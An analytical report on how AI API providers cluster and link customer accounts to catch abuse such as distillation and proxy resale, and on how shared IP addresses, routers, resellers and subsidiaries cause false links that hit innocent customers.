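LinkedIn first grouped accounts that had one or more characteristics in common, then classified each cluster as benign or malicious, according to @Scale's *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (2016), a summary of a talk about the company's method. *Detecting Clusters of Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Xiao, Freeman and Hwa, 2015) grouped accounts by the address and date of registration. A university class that signed up together would form such a group, but the classifier could still find it harmless. This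 avoids treating the group itself as proof, but every account in the group gets the same classification. If a spammer registered 30 accounts from a campus on the day that 20 students joined, either classification would be wrong for some of the 50 accounts.

### What the error rates measure

An error rate for links can look much better than an error rate for the people in a cluster. Suppose one actor has 100 accounts and the provider correctly links every pair of them, which makes 4,950 links. Suppose also that 50 of these accounts each have one false link, each to a different innocent customer. The provider now has a cluster of 150 accounts, and several measures describe how well it did:

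| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Links that are correct | 4,950 of 5,000, or 99% |
| Pairs in the cluster that really have one owner | 4,950 of 11,175, or 44% |
| Accounts in the cluster that belong to the actor | 100 of 150, or 67% |

The first figure, the pairwise precision of the links, is high because one actor's accounts produce links roughly in proportion to the square of their number, while each innocent customer needs only one false link to join the cluster. If the provider bans the whole cluster, a third of the banned accounts belong to innocent customers, and 50 of the 51 banned customers are innocent.

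The results in *EvilCohort* show that errors can also look very different when you count clusters instead of accounts. Stringhini and colleagues tested several thresholds for how many addresses an account must have used before their system would consider it:

| Address threshold | Accounts flagged | False-positive accounts | False-positive communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 135,602 | 9.1% | 42% |
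| 5 | 77,910 | 3% | 44.9% |
| 10 | 25,490 | 1.7% | 41.3% |
| 65 | 1,331 | 0% | 0% |

At the threshold of 10, which Stringhini and colleagues chose for later tests, 48 of 116 communities were mistakes, but these contained only 433 of the 25,490 accounts. They think the mistakes may have come from people who shared a router whose address the internet provider often changed. They also warned that users of the anonymity network Tor could form a false community, because their traffic leaves through a common set of addresses. Higher thresholds missed many more spammers. The system found more than half of the accounts on a list of known spammers at a threshold of 2, about a tenth at 10, and less than 1% at 65.

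The account figures depend on how Stringhini and colleagues defined a mistake. They counted a whole community as malicious if at least 10% of its accounts were on the list. If 37 accounts in a community of 370 were known spammers, the other 333 also counted as correct detections. The low threshold was partly justified because the list contained only accounts that had sent at least ten emails in a day, most of them spam. But the 1.7% excludes any innocent account in a community that met the threshold. In a five-month run, the system flagged about 1.2 million accounts. The webmail service's own filter had caught 59% of them sending at least one spam email on the day of detection, and Stringhini and colleagues counted the other 41% as new discoveries. They examined 100 communities by hand and found signs of automation in each, which supports classifying the communities as malicious but doesn't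 show that every member was.

Zhao and colleagues had no complete list of spammers to compare with BotGraph's results, so they tested the results indirectly. BotGraph had flagged more than 26 million accounts in two months of data, including those it caught through sudden bursts of sign-ups. Almost every group from its graph analysis had usernames that followed a template, such as a fixed number of random letters and digits. They found that 0.44% of the accounts didn't fit their group's template, and used this as their estimate of the false positive rate. At that rate, about 38,000 of the 8.68 million accounts that the graph analysis found in January 2008 would belong to innocent users.

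Their other test used sign-up dates. The spam attack began in 2007, so they assumed that any older account was innocent. These accounts made up 0.08% of those detected but 59.1% of all users. If innocent users in the detected groups had the same mix of sign-up dates as everyone else, dividing the first figure by the second gives an error rate of about 0.13%. But this test would understate the error rate if new customers were more likely to fall into a false cluster. The username test would also work badly on a university that gives its students addresses made from their initials and a number, because innocent students' addresses would fit a template almost perfectly.

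Before these tests, BotGraph also dropped any component in which fewer than 80% of users sent more than three emails a day. Fewer than 10% of all Hotmail accounts sent that many. This check removed groups of ordinary users, such as the roaming phone owners. The low error estimates therefore describe the links and this check together, and the links alone would have produced more errors.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap detected over 2 million accounts in 1,156 campaigns at Facebook. Security specialists there inspected random samples of these accounts and confirmed between 99% and 100% of the sampled accounts as malicious, depending on the type of activity. Cao and colleagues don't give the sample sizes, but this test is more direct than the others because it measures the share of accounts instead of links or clusters.

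An account could be labelled "malicious" even if its owner had done nothing wrong. In the app-installation part of the study, Facebook confirmed 100% of the sample as malicious, but attackers had taken over about 64% of the reviewed accounts through malware or by tricking their owners. When Stringhini and colleagues tested their system on social networks, they also found a community of 5,727 accounts that showed both ordinary and automated behaviour. They concluded that these were hijacked accounts whose owners were still using them. Such a cluster can be correct about who is using the accounts even when almost all the owners are victims.

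Xiao and colleagues report that LinkedIn's classifier had an AUC of 0.98 on clusters held out from training and 0.95 on data from outside the original sample. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious cluster higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. These are good results, but AUC doesn't measure the false-positive rate. The number of innocent people affected depends on the score at which LinkedIn acts, how many clusters are legitimate and how many people each one contains. The classifier identified more than 250,000 fake accounts after LinkedIn put it into use.

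### What carries over to AI accounts

All of these results come from email services and social networks. No public study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report error rates for clusters of AI API accounts, and the older figures would be a poor substitute. Several of the researchers' checks relied on innocent users being people typing at keyboards. Stringhini and colleagues, for example, could recognize some false communities because their activity fell at night, while automated accounts kept working or acted in bursts. But an honest API customer's software may also run all night or start at the same minute every day.

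Facebook's method of inspecting a random sample of accounts could work for an AI provider, but inspection would be harder. On Facebook, inspectors could look for spam photos or followings that an attacker had sold. In a campaign spread as thinly as the Moonshot episode, each account's requests might look much like an innocent customer's, so the inspectors would have to establish who owned each account.

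## Which network addresses do unrelated customers share?

An IP address is one of the easiest signals for a provider to collect because every request includes one, but strangers share addresses very often. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) studied a week of traffic in July 2025 at a large content delivery network, a company that delivers web pages for other sites. The study covered IPv4, the older version of the internet protocol, which still carries most traffic. It found that 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses sent 41% of the requests, and that each of these addresses was probably shared by at least 50 to 100 subscribers.

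Hsu and colleagues recognized these addresses by the shape of their traffic. One household's requests come in bursts, but those of many households add up to a smooth curve that rises by day and falls at night. The researchers used a Fourier transform to break each address's hourly requests into regular waves. They counted an address as "massively shared" if its strongest wave lasted 24 hours and its three strongest waves together explained more than 70% of the variation. When they added up the traffic of ordinary home connections, it took 45 to 160 of them to pass this test consistently. The method therefore misses smaller groups, such as most offices.

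### Offices and universities

In an office, each laptop has a private address that works only inside the local network. When a laptop contacts the internet, the office router replaces the private address with the office's public one and gives the connection a port number so that it can send the reply to the right laptop. This is called network address translation (NAT). The AI provider sees the public address and the port, but not the laptop's private address. Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, compares this in *Multi-User IP Address Detection* (2021) to an office building with one street address and a front desk that sorts the mail.

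A small office may have two AI customers sharing its public network address, and a university may have thousands. They may share it for years, because organizations often keep the same address. Customers in different places can share an address too, because many companies have a virtual private network (VPN) that carries remote employees' traffic through the company's network. An employee at home in another city can then appear to connect from the office's address.

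### Carrier-grade NAT

Internet service providers (ISPs) do the same thing on a larger scale. IPv4 has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and by the early 2010s the regional registries that allocate them had almost none left. Many ISPs responded with carrier-grade NAT (CGNAT), which puts many subscribers behind one public address. Richter, Wohlfart and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Multi-perspective Analysis of Carrier-Grade NAT Deployment* that these subscribers are independent of each other and may be in different places. They didn't choose to share an address and usually don't know they do.

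Hundreds of thousands of people can share one IPv4 address. In *Towards A User-Level Understanding of IPv6 Behavior*, Li and Freeman (2020) examined a random 0.1% of the addresses that people used to reach Facebook in one week. They found 14 IPv4 addresses with more than 200,000 users each, and the busiest had 830,000. The median user appeared at six IPv4 addresses in a week, which is consistent with switching between home, work and phone connections.

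An AI provider has far fewer customers than Facebook, which makes CGNAT harder to notice. If one in 10,000 people behind the busiest address had an API account, the provider would see 83 accounts there. At the same rate, it would see only two accounts behind a CGNAT address with 20,000 subscribers, and that address would look like a family home's. The provider therefore needs outside information to recognize the address as CGNAT.

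### How Cloudflare finds CGNAT addresses

*One IP address, many users* (Giotsas and Fayed, 2025) describes a classifier trained at Cloudflare to sort addresses into three kinds: CGNAT, VPN or proxy, and addresses that belong to a single subscriber. Nothing in a web request reveals that it came through CGNAT, so Giotsas and Fayed first had to find addresses whose type they could establish another way.

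Giotsas and Fayed ran traceroute, a tool that lists the devices a message passes through on its way across the internet, on more than 9,000 RIPE Atlas probes. These are small measuring devices in homes and offices around the world. Each probe traced the route to its own public address. If the route passed through a range of addresses reserved for CGNAT, the ISP was probably translating addresses again after the home router had done so. Giotsas and Fayed also searched ISPs' public records for names containing terms such as "cgnat". Because such records can be out of date, they checked them against reports that the ISP used CGNAT. To find VPN addresses, they used public directories and bought subscriptions to see which addresses they received.

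A set of slides on the same project, Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues' *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*, gives the size of the resulting dataset: 215,770 CGNAT addresses, 179,448 VPN and proxy addresses, and 878,560 others. It also lists the seven features that the classifier uses:

- the variety of user agents, the labels by which browsers and other programs identify themselves
- the variety of TLS signatures, the technical details of how programs set up encrypted connections
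- the variety of websites that the address contacts
- how the traffic is distributed over port numbers
- how much the round-trip time of messages varies
- the difference between round-trip times measured on the basic connection and on the encrypted one
- the number of requests

The classifier measures each feature for the address itself and for the surrounding block of 256 addresses. The block measurements were more informative because ISPs tend to use whole blocks for CGNAT, while VPN addresses are more scattered.

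The classifier correctly identified 98% of addresses in blocks that Giotsas and Fayed had kept out of the training data, and 96% in a separate test on addresses from a proxy list and a mobile operator. It mostly erred by mistaking VPN or proxy addresses for CGNAT. These results are strong, but they cover only addresses whose type could be established. The traceroute evidence may be thin where CGNAT is most common, since most RIPE Atlas probes are in Europe and North America.

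Many websites set a rate limit, a cap on how many requests they accept from one address in a given time. Giotsas and Fayed found that Cloudflare's customers rate-limited CGNAT addresses three times as often as other addresses, although CGNAT traffic was no more automated. At the median CGNAT address, Cloudflare's bot detector classed 4.8% of requests as automated, compared with 4.7% at other addresses. The mean was lower for CGNAT, at 7% compared with 13.1%.

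Request volume probably explains the threefold difference. According to Giotsas and colleagues, CGNAT addresses send 16 times as many requests as unshared ones, so a fixed cap per address can block a thousand people who each send only a few. The threefold figure compares addresses rather than people, and the study doesn't measure how many of the blocked requests were harmless. But it shows that websites penalize shared addresses more often when the traffic gives little reason to. A provider that links accounts by address could make a similar mistake.

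### Security gateways, VPNs and privacy relays

Some companies send all their employees' internet traffic through an outside security service, which checks it for threats and passes it on from its own addresses. The AI provider then sees the security company's address instead of the employer's. Hsu and colleagues examined one such service and found that in 79% of the countries where businesses used it heavily, over 99% of its traffic came from massively shared addresses. Two employees of unrelated firms could appear at the same address for as long as both firms use the service.

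A commercial VPN works in much the same way, except that people sign up for it themselves, often for privacy. It sends its customers' traffic through a small set of exit addresses. A customer may use one exit for an hour and a different one the next time, while strangers use the first. Attackers use VPNs too, so an API provider has some reason to be wary of these addresses. But when the provider bans one person who used an exit, it learns very little about the others who used that exit.

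Privacy relays, such as Apple's iCloud Private Relay, hide a person's address from websites. They usually cover only certain applications, so a company's server is unlikely to use one. An API provider would more often see a relay when a customer signs up or checks a bill in a browser. One account can therefore have two sets of addresses, one for the people who manage it and one for the software that sends its requests. If a provider combines these sets, it may link customers whose browsers once shared a relay, even though their servers have never shared an address.

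Some operators of these services publish lists of their exit addresses, which a provider can use to discount those addresses as evidence of a link between customers. The provider usually has to infer which addresses are shared through CGNAT, as Cloudflare does.

### Cloud servers

Requests from a data centre are normal on an API, because customers often run their software on rented servers, whereas on a shopping site they are unusual and may well come from a bot. Thousands of unrelated AI customers may rent from the same large cloud company, so two accounts' use of its network is hardly evidence that they have the same owner. The API provider has to look at the exact address, and what that address means depends on how the customer set up its servers.

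Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes one common arrangement in *NAT gateways*. A company can put its servers on a private network and connect them to the internet through a NAT gateway, which lets the servers contact outside services but stops outsiders from opening connections to them. When a public gateway sends traffic to the internet, AWS uses the gateway's public address as the source, so the AI provider sees that address no matter how many servers are behind the gateway.

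AWS's *NAT gateway basics* gives a limit of 55,000 simultaneous connections from each address to any one destination, and a customer can attach up to eight addresses to a gateway. AWS also offers a regional gateway that adds addresses automatically when it runs short of ports. An honest company can therefore send a great many requests from one address and then start using another without anyone there deciding to.

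A gateway like this normally belongs to one cloud customer, so two accounts behind it are quite likely to have something in common. But that customer may host applications for other businesses. If a web agency runs applications for 40 clients on its private network, and each client has its own AI account, all 40 accounts may appear at the agency's address. The agency has access to the servers, but it doesn't own its clients' businesses.

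Unrelated customers may also share addresses on serverless platforms, hosted notebooks and build runners. A serverless platform runs a customer's code on whatever machine is free. A hosted notebook lets a student or researcher run code on somebody else's computer through a browser. A build runner is a machine that tests a program each time a developer changes it. The platform's operator usually controls the network, and many customers' requests may leave through the same pool of addresses. One customer might use an address for the few minutes that a test takes, and an unrelated customer might use it next. Some platforms offer fixed addresses, so a provider can't assume that everyone on a platform shares an address with others.

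The usual methods for detecting shared addresses also work less well on API traffic. Hsu and colleagues found that traffic from a cloud address carrying an AI search engine's requests rose and fell smoothly over the day. One company ran the software, but its users' searches triggered the requests, so the traffic looked like that of many people sharing an address. A popular chatbot built on an API could produce the same pattern.

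The team counted user agents to separate crowds from bots in the cloud. About 81% of massively shared cloud traffic on IPv4 came from addresses with several user agents, which they took to be mostly proxies for people, and 19% came from addresses with only one. They acknowledge that this test is rough, and it would be rougher on an API, because one company using several programming languages may send several user agents, and a hundred unrelated companies using the same client library may send only one. An AI provider also can't count how many different websites an address contacts, which is one of Cloudflare's seven features, because it sees only the requests that reach its own service.

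### Addresses that change hands

Two customers can share an address without using it at the same time. Many ISPs periodically give a home connection a new address and pass the old one to another subscriber. Cloud companies also reassign public addresses that customers give up. The API provider sees the same address in its logs before and after, with nothing to mark the change of user.

How long a subscriber keeps an address varies widely. In *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020) followed 15,703 RIPE Atlas probes for 16 months. About 59% kept the same address throughout, while 4% were on connections that changed it about once a day. A provider that used one expiry period for all address-based links would drop them too soon for the first group and far too late for the second.

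Ramanathan and colleagues mainly studied blocklists, which are lists of addresses that have sent spam or taken part in attacks. They collected 151 public lists over 83 days and looked for two kinds of address reuse. To find addresses with several users at once, they contacted users of BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and looked for addresses where two or more replied on different ports. To find addresses that changed hands over time, they looked for blocks of addresses containing a probe whose address changed daily.

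The team found 29,700 blocklisted addresses that several users shared at once and 22,700 that changed hands. About 60% of the blocklists contained at least one address of the first kind, and 53% contained at least one of the second. These are minimum figures, because the methods work only where somebody uses BitTorrent or hosts a probe. Most of the shared addresses had only two detected users. The highest count was 78, but it includes only BitTorrent users, so many more people could have been affected.

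Listings for reused addresses lasted three days on average. If a new subscriber receives the address each day, at least two people would be blamed for something a previous user did. Some reused addresses stayed on the lists for all 44 days of the longer observation period, and the study can't show how much longer they remained.

Of 65 network operators who answered a survey, 59% used blocklists to block traffic directly. Among the 34 respondents who also answered questions about address reuse, 76% said that address changes made blocklists less accurate, and 56% said the same of CGNAT. An AI provider's internal list of addresses used by banned accounts would have the same weakness, and outsiders couldn't inspect it for mistakes.

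### Catching abuse and hitting bystanders

Li and Freeman calculated whom Facebook would affect if it acted against everyone at the addresses abusive accounts had used the day before. If it acted on every IPv4 address that had had at least one abusive account, it would reach 65.8% of the next day's abusive accounts, but also 27.1% of legitimate users.

They repeated the calculation with a stricter rule, which acted only if more than 10% of the accounts at an address had been abusive. They also tried it on IPv6, the newer protocol, both for full addresses and for /64 blocks, which are groups of addresses with the same first 64 bits. The table applies their rates to an invented platform with 10,000 abusive accounts and 990,000 legitimate ones, as if all of them used the protocol in that row:

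| What the platform acts on | Share of abusive accounts needed | Abusive accounts reached | Legitimate accounts hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 address | any | 6,580 | about 268,000 |
| IPv4 address | over 10% | 970 | about 1,600 |
| Full IPv6 address | any | 1,430 | about 8,900 |
| Full IPv6 address | over 10% | 1,300 | about 100 |
| IPv6 /64 block | any | 2,120 | about 8,900 |
| IPv6 /64 block | over 10% | 1,980 | about 2,000 |

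The rule in the first row in effect links an account to a banned one if both used the same address within a day of each other. Only about 2% of the accounts it links are abusive. The stricter IPv4 rule avoids linking more than 99% of the legitimate accounts that the first rule catches, but it misses most of the abuse. Li and Freeman found that 73% of IPv4 addresses with an abusive account also had more than ten legitimate users, so a platform can rarely act on such an address without affecting legitimate users.

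The exact rates probably wouldn't hold for an AI provider. Facebook had caught most of the abusive accounts within a day, so the data are weak evidence about attackers who stay hidden for months. An AI provider also has fewer customers, so fewer honest customers share a typical address. The direction of the tradeoff should still be similar wherever attackers and honest customers use the same networks.

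### What IPv6 does and doesn't solve

IPv6 has so many addresses that an ISP can give every device its own. In Li and Freeman's data, 95% of IPv6 addresses had only one Facebook user in a day, compared with about a third of IPv4 addresses. A full IPv6 address shared by two accounts at about the same time is usually much better evidence of a common owner than a shared IPv4 address.

But such matches are rarer, because devices often change their IPv6 addresses to protect their users' privacy. Li and Freeman found that 84% of the IPv6 addresses each user had on one day were ones that user hadn't used in the previous 27 days. A provider that compared full addresses would therefore miss many accounts with the same owner. It could compare /64 blocks instead, since a home or office often has one to itself. But it would then risk false links again, because only 41% of /64 blocks had a single user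 in a week. For larger blocks, whose addresses share only the first 44 bits, the figure was 16%.

No single block size matches one customer on every network. Li and Freeman estimated that 2.3 million users of the US mobile operator AT&T Mobility appeared in a single /112 block, which contains just 65,536 addresses. Cloud companies may also give customers very small blocks. *Publishing End-Site Prefix Lengths* (Gasser, Bush and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard way for network operators to publish the size of the block each customer gets. In an example from Gasser's 2024 draft, a cloud gives each virtual machine a /120 block, or 256 addresses, and gives premium customers a /64. A provider that treated every /64 as one customer would merge many of that cloud's tenants. The published files could prevent such merging and could also mark CGNAT, but Hsu and colleagues say it isn't clear how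 many operators will adopt them.

IPv6 also helps only when people use it. Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann (2025), in *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption*, cite figures showing that nearly 50% of Google's users could use IPv6 by 2025, but that it made up only about 8% of traffic at AMS-IX, a large internet exchange. They also found that the share of a user's traffic on IPv6 varied greatly between people and from day to day. A provider can therefore expect to see many customers on both protocols, and the same person may seem to have an address to themselves on one protocol but share an address with many others on the other.

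### Telling tenants apart

An investigator who finds two accounts at one address can still look for signs that they belong to separate customers. The investigator should first check when each account used the address, since it may have been reassigned in between.

Port numbers can help distinguish connections when the accounts used the address at the same time. Some CGNAT systems reserve a range of ports for each subscriber, so two accounts that consistently use different ranges may be on different connections. Other systems spread every subscriber's traffic over all the ports, so port numbers can't be used to tell subscribers apart. The API provider would have to record the port of each request along with the address.

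Addresses that stay with one customer are more useful. If a company has sent requests from the same small set of cloud addresses for a year, and no other account has used them, the provider can treat that set as part of the company's normal behaviour. One brief appearance at a shared address would then be weak evidence of a link to another customer. Some customers connect through a private link instead of the public internet, and the provider may then see their private addresses. It shouldn't compare these across customers, because unrelated networks reuse the same private ranges, but it can identify each customer by the link itself.

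An account's history also matters. Suppose a university researcher has used the campus address for two years when a distillation campaign briefly appears there through a hijacked laptop. The researcher's usage may not have changed. This history suggests that the account isn't involved but doesn't prove it, because an attacker can create accounts long before using them or take over an old one. New customers have no such history, even though they are the ones a provider checks most closely when a banned actor may be trying to return.

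### Countries with few IPv4 addresses

People share addresses far more in some countries than in others. Giotsas and Fayed explain that registries allocated the largest blocks of IPv4 addresses decades ago, mostly to organizations in North America and Europe. Countries where people came online later had to use what was left. Hsu and colleagues found that massively shared addresses sent 29% of IPv4 traffic in Europe and 32% in North America, but more than half in Africa and Asia. In Somalia and Guatemala, the figure was 97%.

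False links rise steeply as more customers share each address. Suppose a provider has 1,000 unrelated customers in one country, spread over 500 addresses with two customers each. A rule that links every pair at the same address makes 500 false links. In another country, 1,000 unrelated customers share ten addresses, 100 to each. The same rule makes 49,500 false links, 99 times as many, although the customers in both countries are equally honest.

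Richer countries use CGNAT too. Giotsas and colleagues found the largest numbers of CGNAT addresses in Brazil, India and the United States, while Africa and Central and Southeast Asia had the highest proportions. Giotsas and Fayed also found many networks that used CGNAT even though they had more addresses than users. Address sharing seems to be growing. In Hsu and colleagues' data, massively shared addresses accounted for 36% of IPv4 traffic in January 2024 and 45% in October 2025.

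How much shared addresses affect API customers depends on where their software runs. A Nigerian company that rents servers in a European cloud sends its requests from the same kind of address as its European competitors. Its mobile connection would matter mainly when someone signs up or logs in to manage the account. A student who calls the API from a laptop may send every request from an address shared with many other people. IPv6 would help, but Hsu and colleagues found that less than 20% of Africa's ISP traffic from massively shared addresses came from connections that could also use it, compared with about half in most other regions.

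## What do resellers and model routers hide from the provider?

Two customers who share an office address still have separate accounts, so the provider can tell their requests apart. It often can't when people use a model through another company. For example, a receptionist who books appointments with a dental start-up's software has no account with the AI provider, so the provider receives her requests under the start-up's name.

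Requests commonly reach a provider through four kinds of intermediary: applications, model routers, cloud marketplaces and unauthorized resellers. A model router accepts requests through one interface and forwards them to several model providers. It may use a pool of its own API keys for all its customers, or each customer's own key.

| Arrangement | Path of a request | Account that the provider sees |
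|---|---|---|
| Application | user → application → provider | the application's, for all its users |
| Router with pooled keys | user → application → router → provider | the router's, for all its customers |
| Router with customers' own keys | user → application → router → provider | the application's, at the router's address |
| Cloud marketplace | customer → cloud company → model | the customer's, with the cloud company collecting the bill |
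| Unauthorized reseller | user → reseller → one of many accounts → provider | any of the reseller's accounts |

An application or a pooled router makes many people look like one customer. An unauthorized reseller makes one operator look like many customers.

### Many users behind one key

Suppose the dental start-up has 10,000 users and one in every 1,000 tries to misuse the model. The provider sees repeated violations from one account. If it bans the account, it stops about ten people but also cuts off the other 9,990.

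A violation is much weaker evidence against a large application than against a small one. If each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the rules, the chance that at least one of n users does so is 1 − 0.999^n. For a firm with ten users, this is about 1%. For the start-up with 10,000, it is over 99.99%, so the provider should expect violations even if the start-up is honest and careful. Violations per user would be a better measure than total violations, but the provider may not know how many users there are.

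A ban can also do a lot of damage to customers further down the chain. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) cites a poll of 500 US executives by the automation company Zapier, in which 47% said their enterprise would stop functioning properly if its main AI vendor shut off service the next day. Executives' guesses are weak evidence of what an outage would do, and Zapier sells software in this market. Still, a dental practice that loses its appointment system can't appeal to the AI provider, because it has no account there.

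### Model routers

Developers use routers to switch between models without rewriting their software. OpenRouter, a well-known example, supports both pooled keys and customers' own keys.

With pooled keys, one customer's violation can affect another even if the provider makes no false link, because the router has already put thousands of unrelated businesses into one account. To protect those businesses, the provider needs a way to tell the router's customers apart. Better evidence about who owns the account wouldn't help, because the provider already knows the router owns it.

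When customers bring their own keys, each has a separate account with the provider, but all their requests arrive from the router's addresses. The router is therefore a hub, like the university campus in the earlier example. If 20,000 of a provider's million accounts use one router address, a match on that address is even weaker evidence that two accounts have the same owner than a match at the campus.

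A router can also make unrelated customers' software look identical by translating every request into a standard format. It can make their timing look coordinated too. If one provider's service fails and the router moves thousands of customers to another provider's model in the same minute, the second provider sees a sudden burst of requests from accounts that share an address and a request format. An investigator could count the address, format and timing as three matching signals, but all three would come from the customers' choice of router.

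A provider can avoid most of these errors if it recognizes the router and discounts what the router's customers have in common. This should be easier for a large router that operates openly than for a small one that a few dozen developers use.

### Cloud marketplaces

Many companies buy access to a model from the cloud company that already rents them servers. According to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, or about $2.16 billion, went through Amazon and Google, up from 11% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. ITPro reports that 48% of sales went through cloud providers in the first nine months of 2026. These are shares of revenue, so the share of customers who buy this way could be quite different.

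Amazon and Google collect the payments, but Anthropic sets the prices and contracts directly with the customers. A marketplace therefore doesn't merge its customers into one account as a pooled router does, but it can divide the evidence about each customer between two companies. The cloud company takes the payment, so it is better placed to notice that two customers use the same card, while the model provider decides whether someone has broken its terms. A business that buys some of its access directly and some through a cloud may also look like two customers, because it has a separate billing record with each company.

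Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. Sharing can expose an operator who works on several platforms, but it can also spread mistakes. Suppose a provider wrongly lists a small firm's address as part of a proxy network, and a cloud company suspends the firm because of the list. If the provider then treats the suspension as confirmation, it is counting its own mistake as new evidence. The suspension would be new evidence only if the cloud company had based it on information the provider hadn't supplied.

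### A proxy network with ordinary customers

Anthropic's February disclosure describes a harder problem, in which commercial proxy services resell access to Claude without permission and spread the requests across many fraudulent accounts on Anthropic's API and on cloud platforms. When Anthropic bans one account, the operator replaces it. Anthropic calls this arrangement a "hydra cluster" and says that one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests to make detection harder.

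If one operator ran all 20,000 accounts, as Anthropic believes, the links between them are correct. But the requests sent through the accounts came from more than one actor, and some of the people who sent them took no part in distillation.

Whether the provider can ban only the accounts that a laboratory used depends on how the operator assigns requests to accounts. Suppose the operator picks an account at random for each request, a laboratory sends 10% of all requests, and each account carries six requests a day. After one day, about 53% of the accounts have carried nothing from the laboratory. After ten days, that share falls to 0.9^60, or about 0.2%, which is about 36 of the 20,000 accounts. Almost every account has by then carried both the laboratory's requests and other people's, so sorting accounts into guilty and innocent ones is pointless. If the operator reserved some accounts for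 the laboratory, the provider would have a better chance of separating those accounts from the rest.

On one view, the other customers used a forbidden channel and have to accept losing it. The accounts were fraudulent no matter whose requests they carried, and someone who buys cheap access to Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell it has some reason to suspect the seller. Ordinary customers also give the laboratory cover, even if they don't mean to. If Anthropic spared every network that had ordinary customers, every operator would want to recruit them.

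On the other view, many of these customers may not have known what they were buying. A reseller's website can look like any other software company's. A developer might buy access from a business that bought it from the proxy, and a person using the developer's translation app would be even further from the proxy. We can infer little about what these people knew from Anthropic's word "unrelated", and Anthropic doesn't say how many there were or where they were.

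I think both views support closing the 20,000 accounts, because the operator had no right to sell access through them and the provider can't practically stop the laboratory while leaving them open. The customers' complaint is mainly against the seller. The two views differ on penalties beyond those accounts.

Suppose a developer tests an idea through a cheap service without knowing that it is a proxy. She likes the results, opens her own account with the provider and runs the same code. Her distinctive instructions then appear in both a proxy account and her own. The provider could correctly conclude that one person wrote both sets of requests. But she was only a customer of the proxy and never controlled its account, so a link between her and the proxy's operator would be false.

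The same match could be a valuable lead if a laboratory had written the requests. The match would look the same in both cases, so the provider would have to look at what the person did through the proxy to tell the cases apart.

### Subsidiaries and relay services

Some companies also reach a model through their own subsidiaries or employees. The Free Press Journal summarizes a *Financial Times* investigation from July 2026, which found that Chinese companies had used Claude despite Anthropic's ban. Ant, a payments company, reportedly gave employees corporate accounts connected to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, which developed TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions used through VPNs. Some companies used foreign subsidiaries and cloud platforms, including Microsoft's Azure. The newspaper reported that these practices broke Anthropic's terms but not US or Chinese law.

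The Singapore accounts broke the terms because of who owned the company. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic complained that firms from restricted regions kept gaining access through subsidiaries in other countries. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*, the rule that followed bars any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in unsupported regions, and it also applies to access through cloud services.

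This rule applies whatever the subsidiary does with the model. An accountant in Singapore who summarizes invoices breaks it just as a team collecting training data does. A provider can therefore correctly conclude that two accounts have the same parent company and that both break its terms, without evidence that either took part in distillation.

The ByteDance engineers are harder to classify. Each presumably chose what to ask, and some may have used their subscriptions for private projects. But their employer reimbursed them, so it would also be reasonable to treat the accounts as a company operation. The reimbursement is the best evidence of this, but it appears in ByteDance's records, not Anthropic's. Anthropic would be more likely to see VPN addresses, working hours and coding requests, all of which engineers at unrelated firms could share.

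According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic has responded by monitoring indicators such as the time zone on a user's computer. It has also targeted "transfer station" services, which relay requests through Claude accounts held overseas. A time zone can be useful, but it is weak evidence on its own and doesn't show who employs the user. If the provider sees only the difference from Coordinated Universal Time, a computer in Beijing looks the same as one in Singapore, Manila or Perth. A setting that names Shanghai is more specific, but a student who has moved abroad may never have changed it.

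### Revenue from customers in violation

Customers who broke Anthropic's rules accounted for an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before a planned sale of shares to the public. The filing doesn't identify these customers.

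Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 2 November. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), it repeats the range and gives total revenue of $33.242 billion for the period, so the flagged customers paid between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti made the same calculation in *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026), but its headline overstates the finding by attributing the money to buyers of "grey access" to Claude. The estimate covers violations of Anthropic's usage policies or commercial terms, so it could include a scammer who opened an ordinary account in a supported country. Unauthorized resale may account for much of the money or only a little.

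The figure also doesn't measure how many customers broke the rules. If violators produced 6% of revenue and spent ten times as much as other customers on average, they would have been about 0.6% of customers. If they spent a tenth as much, they would have been about 39%.

Anthropic's estimate of violations doesn't measure how accurately the company identifies violators. It leaves out any violators Anthropic missed and may include honest customers it wrongly identified. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expanded its detection systems in August and September and warned that the estimate may change as it discovers more activity. A higher estimate next year could therefore mean more violations, better detection or more mistakes. The cover of the Anthropic amendment also carries the standard warnings that the prospectus is incomplete and may change, and that no regulator has judged its accuracy.

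The disclosure does show that enforcement can reduce Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic records revenue as it provides the service, so it earns money from a violator until it cuts off access, and it told investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth. It therefore has a financial reason to avoid careless bans, especially of large customers, since losing one student or small developer would make no visible difference to revenue.

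### Labels for individual users

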